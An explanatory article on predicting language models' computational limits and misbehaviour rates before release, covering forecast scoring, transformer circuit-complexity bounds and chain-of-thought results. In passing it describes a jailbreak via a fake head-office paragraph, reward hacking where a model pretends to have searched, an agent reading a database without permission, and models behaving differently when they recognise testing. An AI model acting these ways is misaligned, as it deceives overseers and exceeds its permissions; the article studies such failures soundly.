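# Predicting the computational limits and failures of AI models before deployment

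## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Predicting AI models' limits and failures before deployment is a young field of research that spans computer science, statistics and safety engineering. Deployment means use by real users or inside real systems, rather than in tests. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, test each new model before release, but the tests cover thousands of inputs and a popular model receives many millions. Researchers in the field study how much a developer can infer about what will happen after release from what it knows beforehand.

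A retailer might plan to use a new language model for its customer-service chat. The model would answer questions, look up orders and issue refunds, but its instructions would forbid refunds above 100 pounds.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a customer types "Where is my kettle?", software splits the sentence into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, one operation, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another reworks the numbers for each token separately. The last layer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it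 produces one token. Software draws that token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass on the longer text.

Because of the random draw, the same question can get different replies. Suppose that a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a forbidden refund. This chance is the question's elicitation probability. A tester who asks the question 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the refund. If customers ask it 100,000 times, about ten of those replies will lead to the refund.

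The fixed stack also limits the model, because every token gets the same number of layers whether the customer wants the opening hours or the sum of forty invoices. A model can work around this by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each extra token brings another forward pass, which can use the text written so far. The retailer's model can also use tools. It writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software looks up the order and adds the result to the text for the next pass. A model that pursues a goal through a series of such steps is called an agent.

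What the layers do depends on the weights, billions of numbers that are learned in training rather than set by hand. In the first stage of training, software adjusts the weights over vast amounts of text to raise the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Neither stage produces a specification that an engineer could check the finished model against. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues list this among the long-standing problems of general-purpose models.

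Failures include jailbreaks, reward hacking and rule-breaking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or rules should prevent. For example, a customer pastes in a paragraph supposedly from head office, and the model refunds 900 pounds. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. A model rewarded in training for closing tickets may close them without settling the complaints. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Rule-breaking means that an agent acts outside its instructions or permissions without a user asking it to, as when the retailer's model fails to find an order and opens a database it has no permission to read.

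### Five questions that look like one

The retailer's manager wants to know whether the new model will fail. That could mean any of five questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

A prediction could be about what a model cannot compute at all. For example, a model might be given an out-of-order list of a parcel's three hundred depot transfers and asked where the parcel is now. Whether a transformer of a given depth can solve every such list in one forward pass is a mathematical question about its design, and a proof that it cannot would hold whatever its weights. Tests are poor evidence of such a limit, since a failure may only reflect a badly posed question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish lower bounds on ability but no upper bounds. They cite a security benchmark in which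 GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

The manager may care more about which tasks the model will fail even though it could in principle do them. This kind of forecast is about single queries, such as whether the model will answer a particular warranty question correctly. An impossibility proof helps little here, because most warranty questions are well within a transformer's computational limits and the model still gets some of them wrong.

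A misbehaviour rate is the share of responses in which a stated kind of unwanted behaviour occurs, such as 40 unauthorised refund promises in 100,000 replies. If the retailer can predict this rate, it can set money aside for those promises without knowing which conversations will contain them. But the rate depends on what customers ask as well as on the model. If the January sales bring ten times as many refund requests, the rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs in use and those in the tests.

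A low failure rate is also weak evidence that no input triggers a failure. Some odd paragraph may get the 900-pound refund every time. Ordinary customers would almost never type it, so it would hardly affect the rate, but a fraudster has to find it only once and can then publish it. Chan notes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that users jailbroke GPT-4 shortly after its release, despite extensive testing beforehand. More testing can find such inputs but cannot show that none is left. Computability theory also limits what any general procedure could certify about programs' behaviour on every input.

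The last thing to predict is whether a kind of failure will appear that no one has named in advance. A grader, the person or model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour in question, may be looking for unauthorised refunds and miss a reply that falsely reports a telephone call to the warehouse. Barnett and Thiergart treat this as a basic limit of testing, since evaluators have to know what to look for. A checkable forecast is still possible. Williams and colleagues committed to the hypothesis that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. That threshold assumes their audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. On a service with ten million replies a day, a failure just under the threshold would occur about 300 times a day.

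### What a forecaster has before release

The developer has the model's design, weights and training records, smaller or earlier models of the same family, test results, and users' conversations with the previous model. A mathematician may be able to prove from the design that some tasks are impossible under any setting of the weights. The developer can extrapolate from smaller models to the larger one. It can also estimate how often the new model will misbehave by having it respond to old conversations and counting the misbehaviour in its responses, as OpenAI does in what it calls deployment simulation. Training records show which behaviour earned a high score, and therefore where reward hacking might raise the score.

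Outsiders have far less, often only published documents and the ability to send queries. The retailer is an outsider. It has its own customers' past chats, which the developer may lack, but no one has the messages customers will send next month.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast is most convincing when the forecaster fixes both the forecast and the scoring method before seeing the outcome. Preregistration lets others check this by putting both in a dated public record, though it can be more or less strict. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved their method after the release, filed revised forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They therefore made the revised forecasts after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes.

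The easiest thing to judge is whether a forecast correctly predicted if the misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate barely changes, getting the direction right is a matter of chance, so Williams and colleagues report directional accuracy for behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues measure the size of the error as a factor, dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 unauthorised refunds per 100,000 replies and the outcome is 40, the error is a factor of 4. A forecast of 160 would give the same error. In the first case, the difference of 30 per 100,000 would look negligible, although the retailer faces four times the losses it planned for. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they add half an event to each count and one to the number of responses before dividing. Rare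 events still need caution, because a true rate of 4 in 100,000 will often produce 2 or 6 events in a sample of that size by chance.

For their formal tests, the same researchers instead used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. This score suits statistical testing better, but it gives more weight to common behaviours. Missing a doubling at 200 per 100,000 adds about a hundred times as much to the score as missing one at 2 per 100,000, so an error in forecasting rudeness can outweigh an error in forecasting a rarer but more serious behaviour, such as leaking a home address.

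Calibration is agreement between stated and observed frequencies. A forecast of a rate is calibrated if it is close to the outcome. Forecasts about single queries are calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers given a 70 per cent chance of being right are right. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, but zero may be unattainable. The earlier version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best possible forecast, 0.7 on every toss, scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. A forecast of 0.5 on every toss scores 0.25, which is not much worse.

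The coin example also shows that calibration is not enough. If the retailer's model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, a forecaster who gives every question a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer is perfectly calibrated but does not help the manager decide which questions to pass to a human.

A score therefore means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that the method must beat. Zhou and colleagues relay results from a competition in which artificial agents navigate an arena. Always predicting the most common outcome gave a Brier score of 0.453, predicting the average success rate of all agents gave 0.248, and predicting each agent's own average gave 0.176. A trained predictor that used every feature of the task scored 0.148. Most of the improvement therefore required almost no insight into the individual task. People can do worse than such averages. In experiments by Dreyfuss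 and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues also report, lay participants who forecast an AI's successes scored about 0.25, no better than answering "50 per cent" every time.

For misbehaviour rates, the natural baseline is to predict the same rate as the last model's, which can be surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose the retailer tracks four misbehaviours and a forecasting method is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.5. In this invented example, all figures except the error factors are per 100,000 replies.

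| Misbehaviour | Old model | Method's forecast | New model | Error of "no change" | Error of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a refund outside policy | 40 | 60 | 44 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Invented delivery date | 100 | 130 | 90 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Leak of another customer's address | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| False report of having checked an order | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

A forecast of "no change" is more accurate than the method in three rows out of four, because most rates barely move from one model to the next and the method's error is then larger than the change it is meant to detect. But only the method warns of the fourfold rise in false reports, and its forecasts are off by a smaller factor on average, 1.4 against 1.8. Which forecast is better therefore depends on whether the score counts rows or takes the size of the errors into account.

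Williams and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-5.4. Their method had a better likelihood score than a forecast of "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. By factor error, it was closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A method like this is worth using when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

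### Two statements of the aim

In April 2024 Alan Chan, writing for the research organisation GovAI, proposed "prediction evaluations", which test forecasters as well as models. The forecasters receive the results of an initial set of tests on a model and predict the results of a separate set, which they are not allowed to run. A judge then compares their predictions with the results. In Chan's main example, a regulator that licenses high-risk models builds new tests with a wider variety of inputs than the developer used. It describes the tests to the developer's staff, who are kept in a monitored setting, and asks them to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each one. A developer that scores near 50 per cent does not understand how its model's behaviour carries over to new cases. The regulator might then demand more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release.

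A score of 50 per cent is the right baseline for an uninformed forecaster only if the model succeeds at about half the tasks. If it succeeds at 95 in 100, predicting success every time scores 95 per cent. Chan also suggests a fairer baseline, the score of a control group that knows little beyond the model's size and the computing power used to train it. He wants scores to reflect the direction of the error too, because a developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may release a model it should have held back. But penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to overestimate everything, so he suggests that judges also assess the reasoning behind a forecast.

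Chan raises the objection to his own scheme that a developer in doubt could run more tests instead of forecasting. More tests would cover more cases, but they wouldn't show how well anyone can predict what happens in the untested ones. A harder problem is that some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are being tested, and may behave the same way in both sets of tests but differently with customers. Failure in a prediction evaluation is therefore stronger evidence of poor understanding than success is of good understanding.

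Zhou and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, make predictability a property of the system, something to design for and select for. They set this aim apart from proving a system correct on every input and from raising its average accuracy. What they want to anticipate is "validity", any measurable outcome that matters, such as correctness or safety, and they leave the exact wording of an answer free to surprise. They define the unpredictability Q of a system in use as the lowest expected loss that any predictor from a given family can reach:

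Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s the system and u the user. The predictor p̂ gives probabilities for the validity V, v is the actual validity, and S is a loss such as the Brier score. F is the family of predictors that a given budget allows, so a system may be unpredictable with a small budget and predictable with a larger one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average validity of 62.5 per cent. A simple formula can predict one car's success from how winding the road is, but another car's failures follow no pattern that road and fog can explain.

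High predictability does not by itself make a model good. In another of their examples, a model routes complaints to one of five departments, and a router that always picks a wrong department is as predictable as a perfect one. They define predictability as the probability that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether a complaint will reach the right department. For a router that picks at random, they give a predictability of 0.20, equal to its accuracy. By their definition it should be 0.80, because a predictor that always answers "wrong department" would be right 80 per cent of the time.

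The case for the programme does not depend on that figure. Suppose one model answers 900 of the retailer's 1,000 questions correctly, and its 100 errors follow no pattern. Another answers 800 correctly and fails on exactly the 200 about foreign orders. If the retailer knows this and sends those questions to its staff, the weaker model gives no wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that predictability should take priority over performance, which seems right when an undetected error is expensive but doubtful when the retailer need only apologise for it. Real failures are also harder to separate from successes. In work on GPT-3 models that reformatted data, a small separate model predicted the chance of success on each task, and tasks below 1 per cent were rejected. This avoided only 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

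## What a transformer's design rules out

Some of a model's limits follow from the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can carry out one after another. If a task requires more successive steps than this on long inputs, no setting of the weights can get every case right in one pass. It is hard to prove that a task requires that many steps, because a task that looks sequential may have a shortcut.

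There is a shortcut for finding the parcel after three hundred depot transfers listed in jumbled order. Counting the arrivals and departures at each depot is quicker than tracing the route one transfer at a time. The depot with one more arrival than departures has the parcel, and if there is no such depot, the parcel is back where it began. The counts don't depend on each other, so a machine with enough parallel parts can do them all at once. To show that some other task has no such shortcut, researchers need an exact account of what a fixed number of parallel stages can compute, which they take from circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science.

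### Circuits and TC0

A circuit here is a diagram of a computation. Inputs of 0 or 1 pass through gates, each of which computes a simple function, until a final gate gives a yes or a no. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

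A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method that works for inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve when the depth stays the same for every n and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, with any number of inputs. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0.

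No AC0 family can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, but adding majority gates makes it possible. With some constant 0s or 1s as extra inputs, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least k ones, for any chosen k. A circuit can run this test for every k at once, use the results to work out whether the count is exactly 1, exactly 3, exactly 5 and so on, and pass these answers to an OR gate. The circuit's depth does not grow with the length of the string.

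Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers of limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, piece by piece. Each layer multiplies, divides and adds numbers, and its attention operation averages values from up to all n input tokens. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can perform each of these operations. Stacking the circuits for every layer gives a circuit whose depth is the number of layers times a constant, and neither factor grows with the input.

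The theorem assumes that every number inside the transformer has at most c × log n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to tell positions apart, since numbering a million of them takes 20 bits. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, later extended the limit to numbers whose bit count grows as any fixed power of n. Real models are more restricted, using 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that constant precision confines a transformer to AC0, so it cannot even compute parity on long enough inputs. They also pointed out that hardware rounds after each addition, whereas the earlier proofs round a long sum only once, at the end. With rounding after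 each addition, they could prove the TC0 limit at logarithmic precision for fixed-point numbers, but not for the floating-point numbers that real models use.

The limit also depends on the kind of attention. Standard attention, called softmax, gives every earlier token some weight. Theorists also study average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score, and unique-hard attention, which puts all the weight on one token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists the limit as TC0 for softmax and average-hard attention at logarithmic precision, and AC0 for unique-hard attention.

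The circuits must also be uniform, meaning that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for any input length n. Without this condition, each length could have an unrelated circuit with the answers built in, and some circuit families would solve problems that no algorithm can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is for uniform TC0, so it can be compared directly with ordinary classes of algorithms.

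### Five parcels and a list of swaps

Suppose parcels A to E are on shelves 1 to 5, in that order, and a warehouse log lists a series of swaps. The first line swaps the contents of shelves 1 and 3, which turns ABCDE into CBADE. The second swaps shelves 3 and 5, which gives CBEDA. The third swaps shelves 2 and 4, which gives CDEBA and leaves parcel A on shelf 5. Someone who reads the log in order has to remember only the current arrangement, which is one of 120 possibilities, but must update it at every line, so a thousand lines take a thousand successive updates.

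A faster method merges neighbouring lines in pairs, replacing every two swaps with the single rearrangement of the shelves they produce. Each merger is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The first round turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, the next leaves 256, and after ten rounds only one remains. Doubling the length of the log adds one round, so the number of rounds grows as the logarithm of n. This places the problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size whose gates have at most two inputs.

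A cleverer method that used a constant number of rounds would have to do more than count the swaps, because their order matters. If the first two swaps trade places, parcel A ends up on shelf 3 instead of shelf 5. Order also matters with four parcels, but TC0 circuits can solve that problem because the rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler parts that counting can handle. Algebraists call such a system solvable. The rearrangements of five objects are not solvable, and in the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that this makes the five-object problem NC1-complete, meaning that a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five objects. A constant-depth solution for the shelves would therefore give constant-depth solutions for everything in NC1, including the evaluation of arbitrary logical formulas.

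Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but no one has proved the conjecture, which is written TC0 ≠ NC1. A proof may be a long way off, since Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 equals P, the apparently much larger class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Theorists have shown that if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can track five objects through swap lists of every length in a single pass.

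The same problem occurs within more familiar tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a series of twelve chess moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. A model that could always give the final position of a game could therefore also track these swaps. The proof covers moves written as only a starting square and an ending square. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. The paper reports a similar dependence on wording in stories about who holds which object. A forecaster therefore can't judge a task's difficulty from its subject matter.

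### Following a path

If the depot list mixes the transfers of many parcels and leaves out the parcel numbers, the retailer can still find the depots where routes end by counting, but can't determine that way whether the parcel that left Leeds is the one that reached Dover. That requires checking whether a chain of transfers joins the two. This is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding from a list of links whether a path leads from one point to another.

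If links run both ways, connectivity is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only as the logarithm of n. If they run one way, as transfers do, it is complete for NL, which contains L. Both classes contain NC1, so the conjecture that implies a single pass can't solve the five-shelves problem also implies that it can't solve connectivity.

Connectivity can also be solved in few rounds. The first round finds every pair of depots joined by at most two transfers, the second combines those results to cover up to four transfers, and ten rounds cover up to 1,024. In both examples, a fixed number of layers is too few for large enough inputs, but the number required grows very slowly with input size.

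### What written steps add

The single-pass theorem does not cover a model that writes a chain of thought and reads it back. In the shelf example, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each pass then needs only the latest arrangement and the next line of the log, and even a shallow transformer can work out the next arrangement from those.

Li and colleagues generalized this idea. For any circuit with T gates, they construct a transformer that computes it in T written steps, one gate per step. The code that marks each position in the text also specifies the next gate's type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention retrieves the two input values, the rest of the layer applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. The next pass can then use that result as an input, however many sequential steps it took to compute.

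Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Models of low depth solved it when they wrote out their steps, but without written steps accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five objects. Training on chains of thought gives a model more information, which could explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without writing them down and reading them back. These models did much worse, which supports the explanation that chains of thought help by letting a model compute in successive steps.

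How much computational power a chain of thought adds to a transformer depends on how the chain's length grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved most of the results below in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

| Written steps for input length n | What a transformer can compute | Steps if n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | 0 |
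| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | 10 |
| About n | Everything a machine with finitely many states can, including the five shelves | 1,000 |
| About n² | Also one-way graph connectivity, by a known construction | 1,000,000 |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Depends on the power |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can compute | No limit |

For the logarithmically many steps in the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal could show only that a transformer stays within L, and they found no concrete problem on which such steps helped. Li and colleagues then gave a tighter argument, which holds at the precisions for which they had proved limits on a single pass. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of 20 tokens has only about a million possible texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer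 would have written. Because the chain's length is logarithmic in n, the number of possible texts grows only as a power of n, so the circuit keeps its constant depth and polynomial size.

In the last row, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A transformer has no tape, but it can write a record of each step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all past movements, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that this works with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision. Actual models have a maximum text length, so the unlimited case describes the design rather than any product.

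These positive results also depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use average-hard attention, a slightly altered rule for rescaling the numbers in each layer, and attention that excludes the current token. They think running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is probably impractical.

### The shortest sufficient chain

Developers want short chains of thought because longer ones take more time and money. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for several tasks the chain of thought cannot be much shorter than the input. Its proof for parity doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but it assumes unique-hard attention.

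The proof starts by fixing a small share of the input bits, chosen so that each number inside the transformer depends on at most c of the others, where c is a constant. In a model with L layers and H attention heads (units that run in parallel) per layer, a chain of T tokens then depends on at most about c × H × L × T of the free bits. If T grows more slowly than the input, fixing those bits too determines every token in the chain and the final answer, while most of the input is still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the answer can't be determined until every bit is fixed. To compute parity, the chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input.

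The same bound applies to finding the median of a list and computing the middle digit of a product. For the whole product of two N-digit numbers, Amiri and colleagues constructed a chain of about N × log N steps, well below the N² steps of the method taught in schools. For one-way connectivity, a chain proportional to the length of the written list is necessary and sufficient in their setting. That is shorter than the quadratic chain in the table, but their setting allows a different transformer for each input length.

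The tokens also have to carry information. Some researchers have trained models to write rows of dots before an answer, to give them extra computation without visible reasoning. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing parity this way under unique-hard attention, a simplified kind of attention, would require a row that grows faster than any fixed power of the input length. This is mildly reassuring for anyone monitoring a model's written reasoning, because a long calculation of this kind has to leave readable traces. But the proof covers only computations like parity under this kind of attention.

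*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives the exact number of steps that a single-layer transformer with hard attention must write out to solve certain tasks. In one task, the model gets a list of n numbers, each pointing to a place in the list, and must start at the first place and follow t pointers. With one head, this takes exactly t written steps whenever n is greater than 2t, so following ten pointers through a list of 21 numbers takes ten steps. Finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string takes k steps, and adding heads doesn't reduce that number once the string is long enough.

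### More layers and other architectures

The shelves and the depots need only logarithmically many rounds, so a designer could let the depth grow with the input. One way is to use a looped transformer, which sends all its tokens through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. It also cites a result that a looped transformer can do strictly more than a chain of thought when both have logarithmically many rounds. In the shelves example, this is because each loop can merge all neighbouring pairs of rearrangements at once, whereas each written token adds only one more result.

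*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that adding a layer can greatly reduce the size a transformer needs for a task. The task is a series of L lookups, each in a different table. Each result, together with a number from the query, selects the row to read in the next table. The tables appear in reverse order, followed by the query. Because each token can draw only on earlier ones, the model processes the last table it will need before it reaches anything that determines the row. A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task at a very modest size, and so can a single layer with L written steps. With L layers and no written steps, the model must be far larger once the input is long enough.

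The proof rules out L layers when the number of heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits per number, is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), where n is the input length in tokens. For two layers, that power is 1/256. If the product is 1,000, which is small for a language model, the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 10^768 tokens. Actual failures might begin at much shorter lengths, but this proof doesn't establish where.

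State-space models, a rival design, look better suited to tracking things. They read tokens in order and update a list of numbers, the state, by a rule of the form

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where hᵢ is the state after token i, xᵢ represents the token, and the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ determine how the old state and the new token combine. Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known versions, S4 and Mamba, nevertheless fall within TC0. In S4 the matrix A is the same at every step, and in Mamba it only multiplies each number in the state by a factor. Either way, a constant-depth circuit can calculate the combined effect of many steps directly.

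The limit disappears if each token can select an arbitrary matrix. A swap of shelves 1 and 3 then selects the matrix that exchanges the first and third entries of the state, so the state keeps track of where each parcel is. Older recurrent networks, which apply a nonlinear function at every step, can also track the parcels. Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested in their 2022 paper that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The altered state-space model qualifies that idea, because it can solve problems outside TC0 and hardware can still run it in logarithmically many parallel rounds. When Merrill and colleagues wrote, it was not yet known whether the altered model works well in large language models.

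### From theorem to forecast

A developer can't use these theorems to predict the input length at which a particular model, say one with 60 layers, will fail, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. If a layer could perform one round of mergers, 30 layers would be enough for about a billion swaps, more than anyone would put into a prompt. A transformer could therefore obey the TC0 limit and still be right about every log the retailer ever gives it. The theorems also concern methods that are right on every input, so a model that fails on one list in a million counts as unable to solve the problem, even though it might be accurate enough for the retailer.

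Training may also fail to find weights that compute a function, even when such weights exist. Parity is in TC0, and theorists have constructed transformers that compute it, yet trained transformers struggle with it on long strings unless they write out steps. Amiri and colleagues relate this to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, which is always N for the parity of N bits. Hahn and Rofin had shown that a transformer can represent highly sensitive functions only with finely balanced weights, where a small change causes a large error, and training rarely settles on such weights. Amiri and colleagues found the same pattern within single answers when they trained a small transformer on multiplication. Its accuracy on 12-digit binary products fell in the middle digits, which are the most sensitive.

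Circuit complexity would not have predicted those errors, since multiplication is also in TC0. Merrill and colleagues found a similar case when they trained several designs on three tracking problems, each with 60 possible states. The first was a version of the five-object problem. The second was addition, where the order of the terms doesn't matter. In the third, the order matters but TC0 circuits can solve the problem. Recurrent networks learned all three with a single layer. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew, on both the first and third problems.

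A forecaster should therefore rely more on proofs that a transformer cannot do a task than on proofs that it can. If the assumptions of an impossibility proof fit the model, no amount of training can overcome the limit. A proof that a transformer can do a task shows that one setting of the weights works, but the trained model's weights may be far from it. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between such theorems and trained models a central challenge for the field, and experiments on real models are the obvious way to look for it.

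The limits on a single pass matter most when a developer doesn't let the model write out steps or use tools, as with a fraud filter that reads a message and answers yes or no in one token. They matter much less for an agent, because it can run code. The retailer's model could pass the warehouse log to a ten-line program that applies the swaps in order, even if the log had a million lines. The forecaster would then have to predict whether the model will call the program and whether it will copy the log correctly, and neither can be determined from the transformer's depth.

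## Whether the predicted limits appear in real models

Researchers can test a forecast that a model will do worse at one task than at another, even though they cannot check a theorem about ever-longer inputs on a finite model. The result is evidence about the underlying theory only if the theory gave a reason to expect the difference. Some of the best-tested forecasts of this kind are based on the training task rather than on the transformer's design.

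### Ciphers and the pull of likely text

Language models first learn to predict the next token of internet text. From this, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text, when the task is common online and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely text. The paper predicted these effects even in tasks with exactly one right answer, where likelihood should make no difference.

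Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model that decodes a message has to find the most probable output given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. If a model understood the code perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer except the right one, and the second wouldn't matter. When its understanding is imperfect, several answers remain possible, and the second factor helps decide between them. If a message fits "a bridge of their owl" 1.5 times as well as "a bridge of their own", but "own" is a hundred times likelier in that sentence, then "own" comes out about 67 times as probable, even though "owl" is correct. GPT-4 made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should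 look as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

Their main test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural example for explaining the idea. The other 22 shifts are rare. The researchers encoded 100 news sentences with each shift, told the model the shift and showed it a worked example. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift.

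To vary the likelihood of the answer, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. Another language model swapped in unlikely words of the same length, turning "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make the least likely set. The coded versions of all three sets were about equally improbable, so the likelihood of the input could not explain a difference in accuracy.

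| Task given to GPT-4 | Likelier version | Accuracy | Less likely version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence as the answer | 51% | Shuffled words as the answer | 13% |
| Decode ordinary sentences | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence as the input | 21% | Unlikely text as the input | 11% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
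| Apply a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

In a large sample of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber those of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, while descending order is mentioned only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 shows a gap between the two directions when sorting words but not when sorting numbers, which supports frequency as the explanation rather than a general difficulty with sorting backwards. Trouble with spelling doesn't explain the cipher results either, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly.

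Circuit complexity could not have predicted these gaps, because all 25 shifts are equally easy by that measure. Each letter of a decoded message depends on one letter of the coded message and on the shift, so a shallow circuit can decode all the letters at once, whatever the shift.

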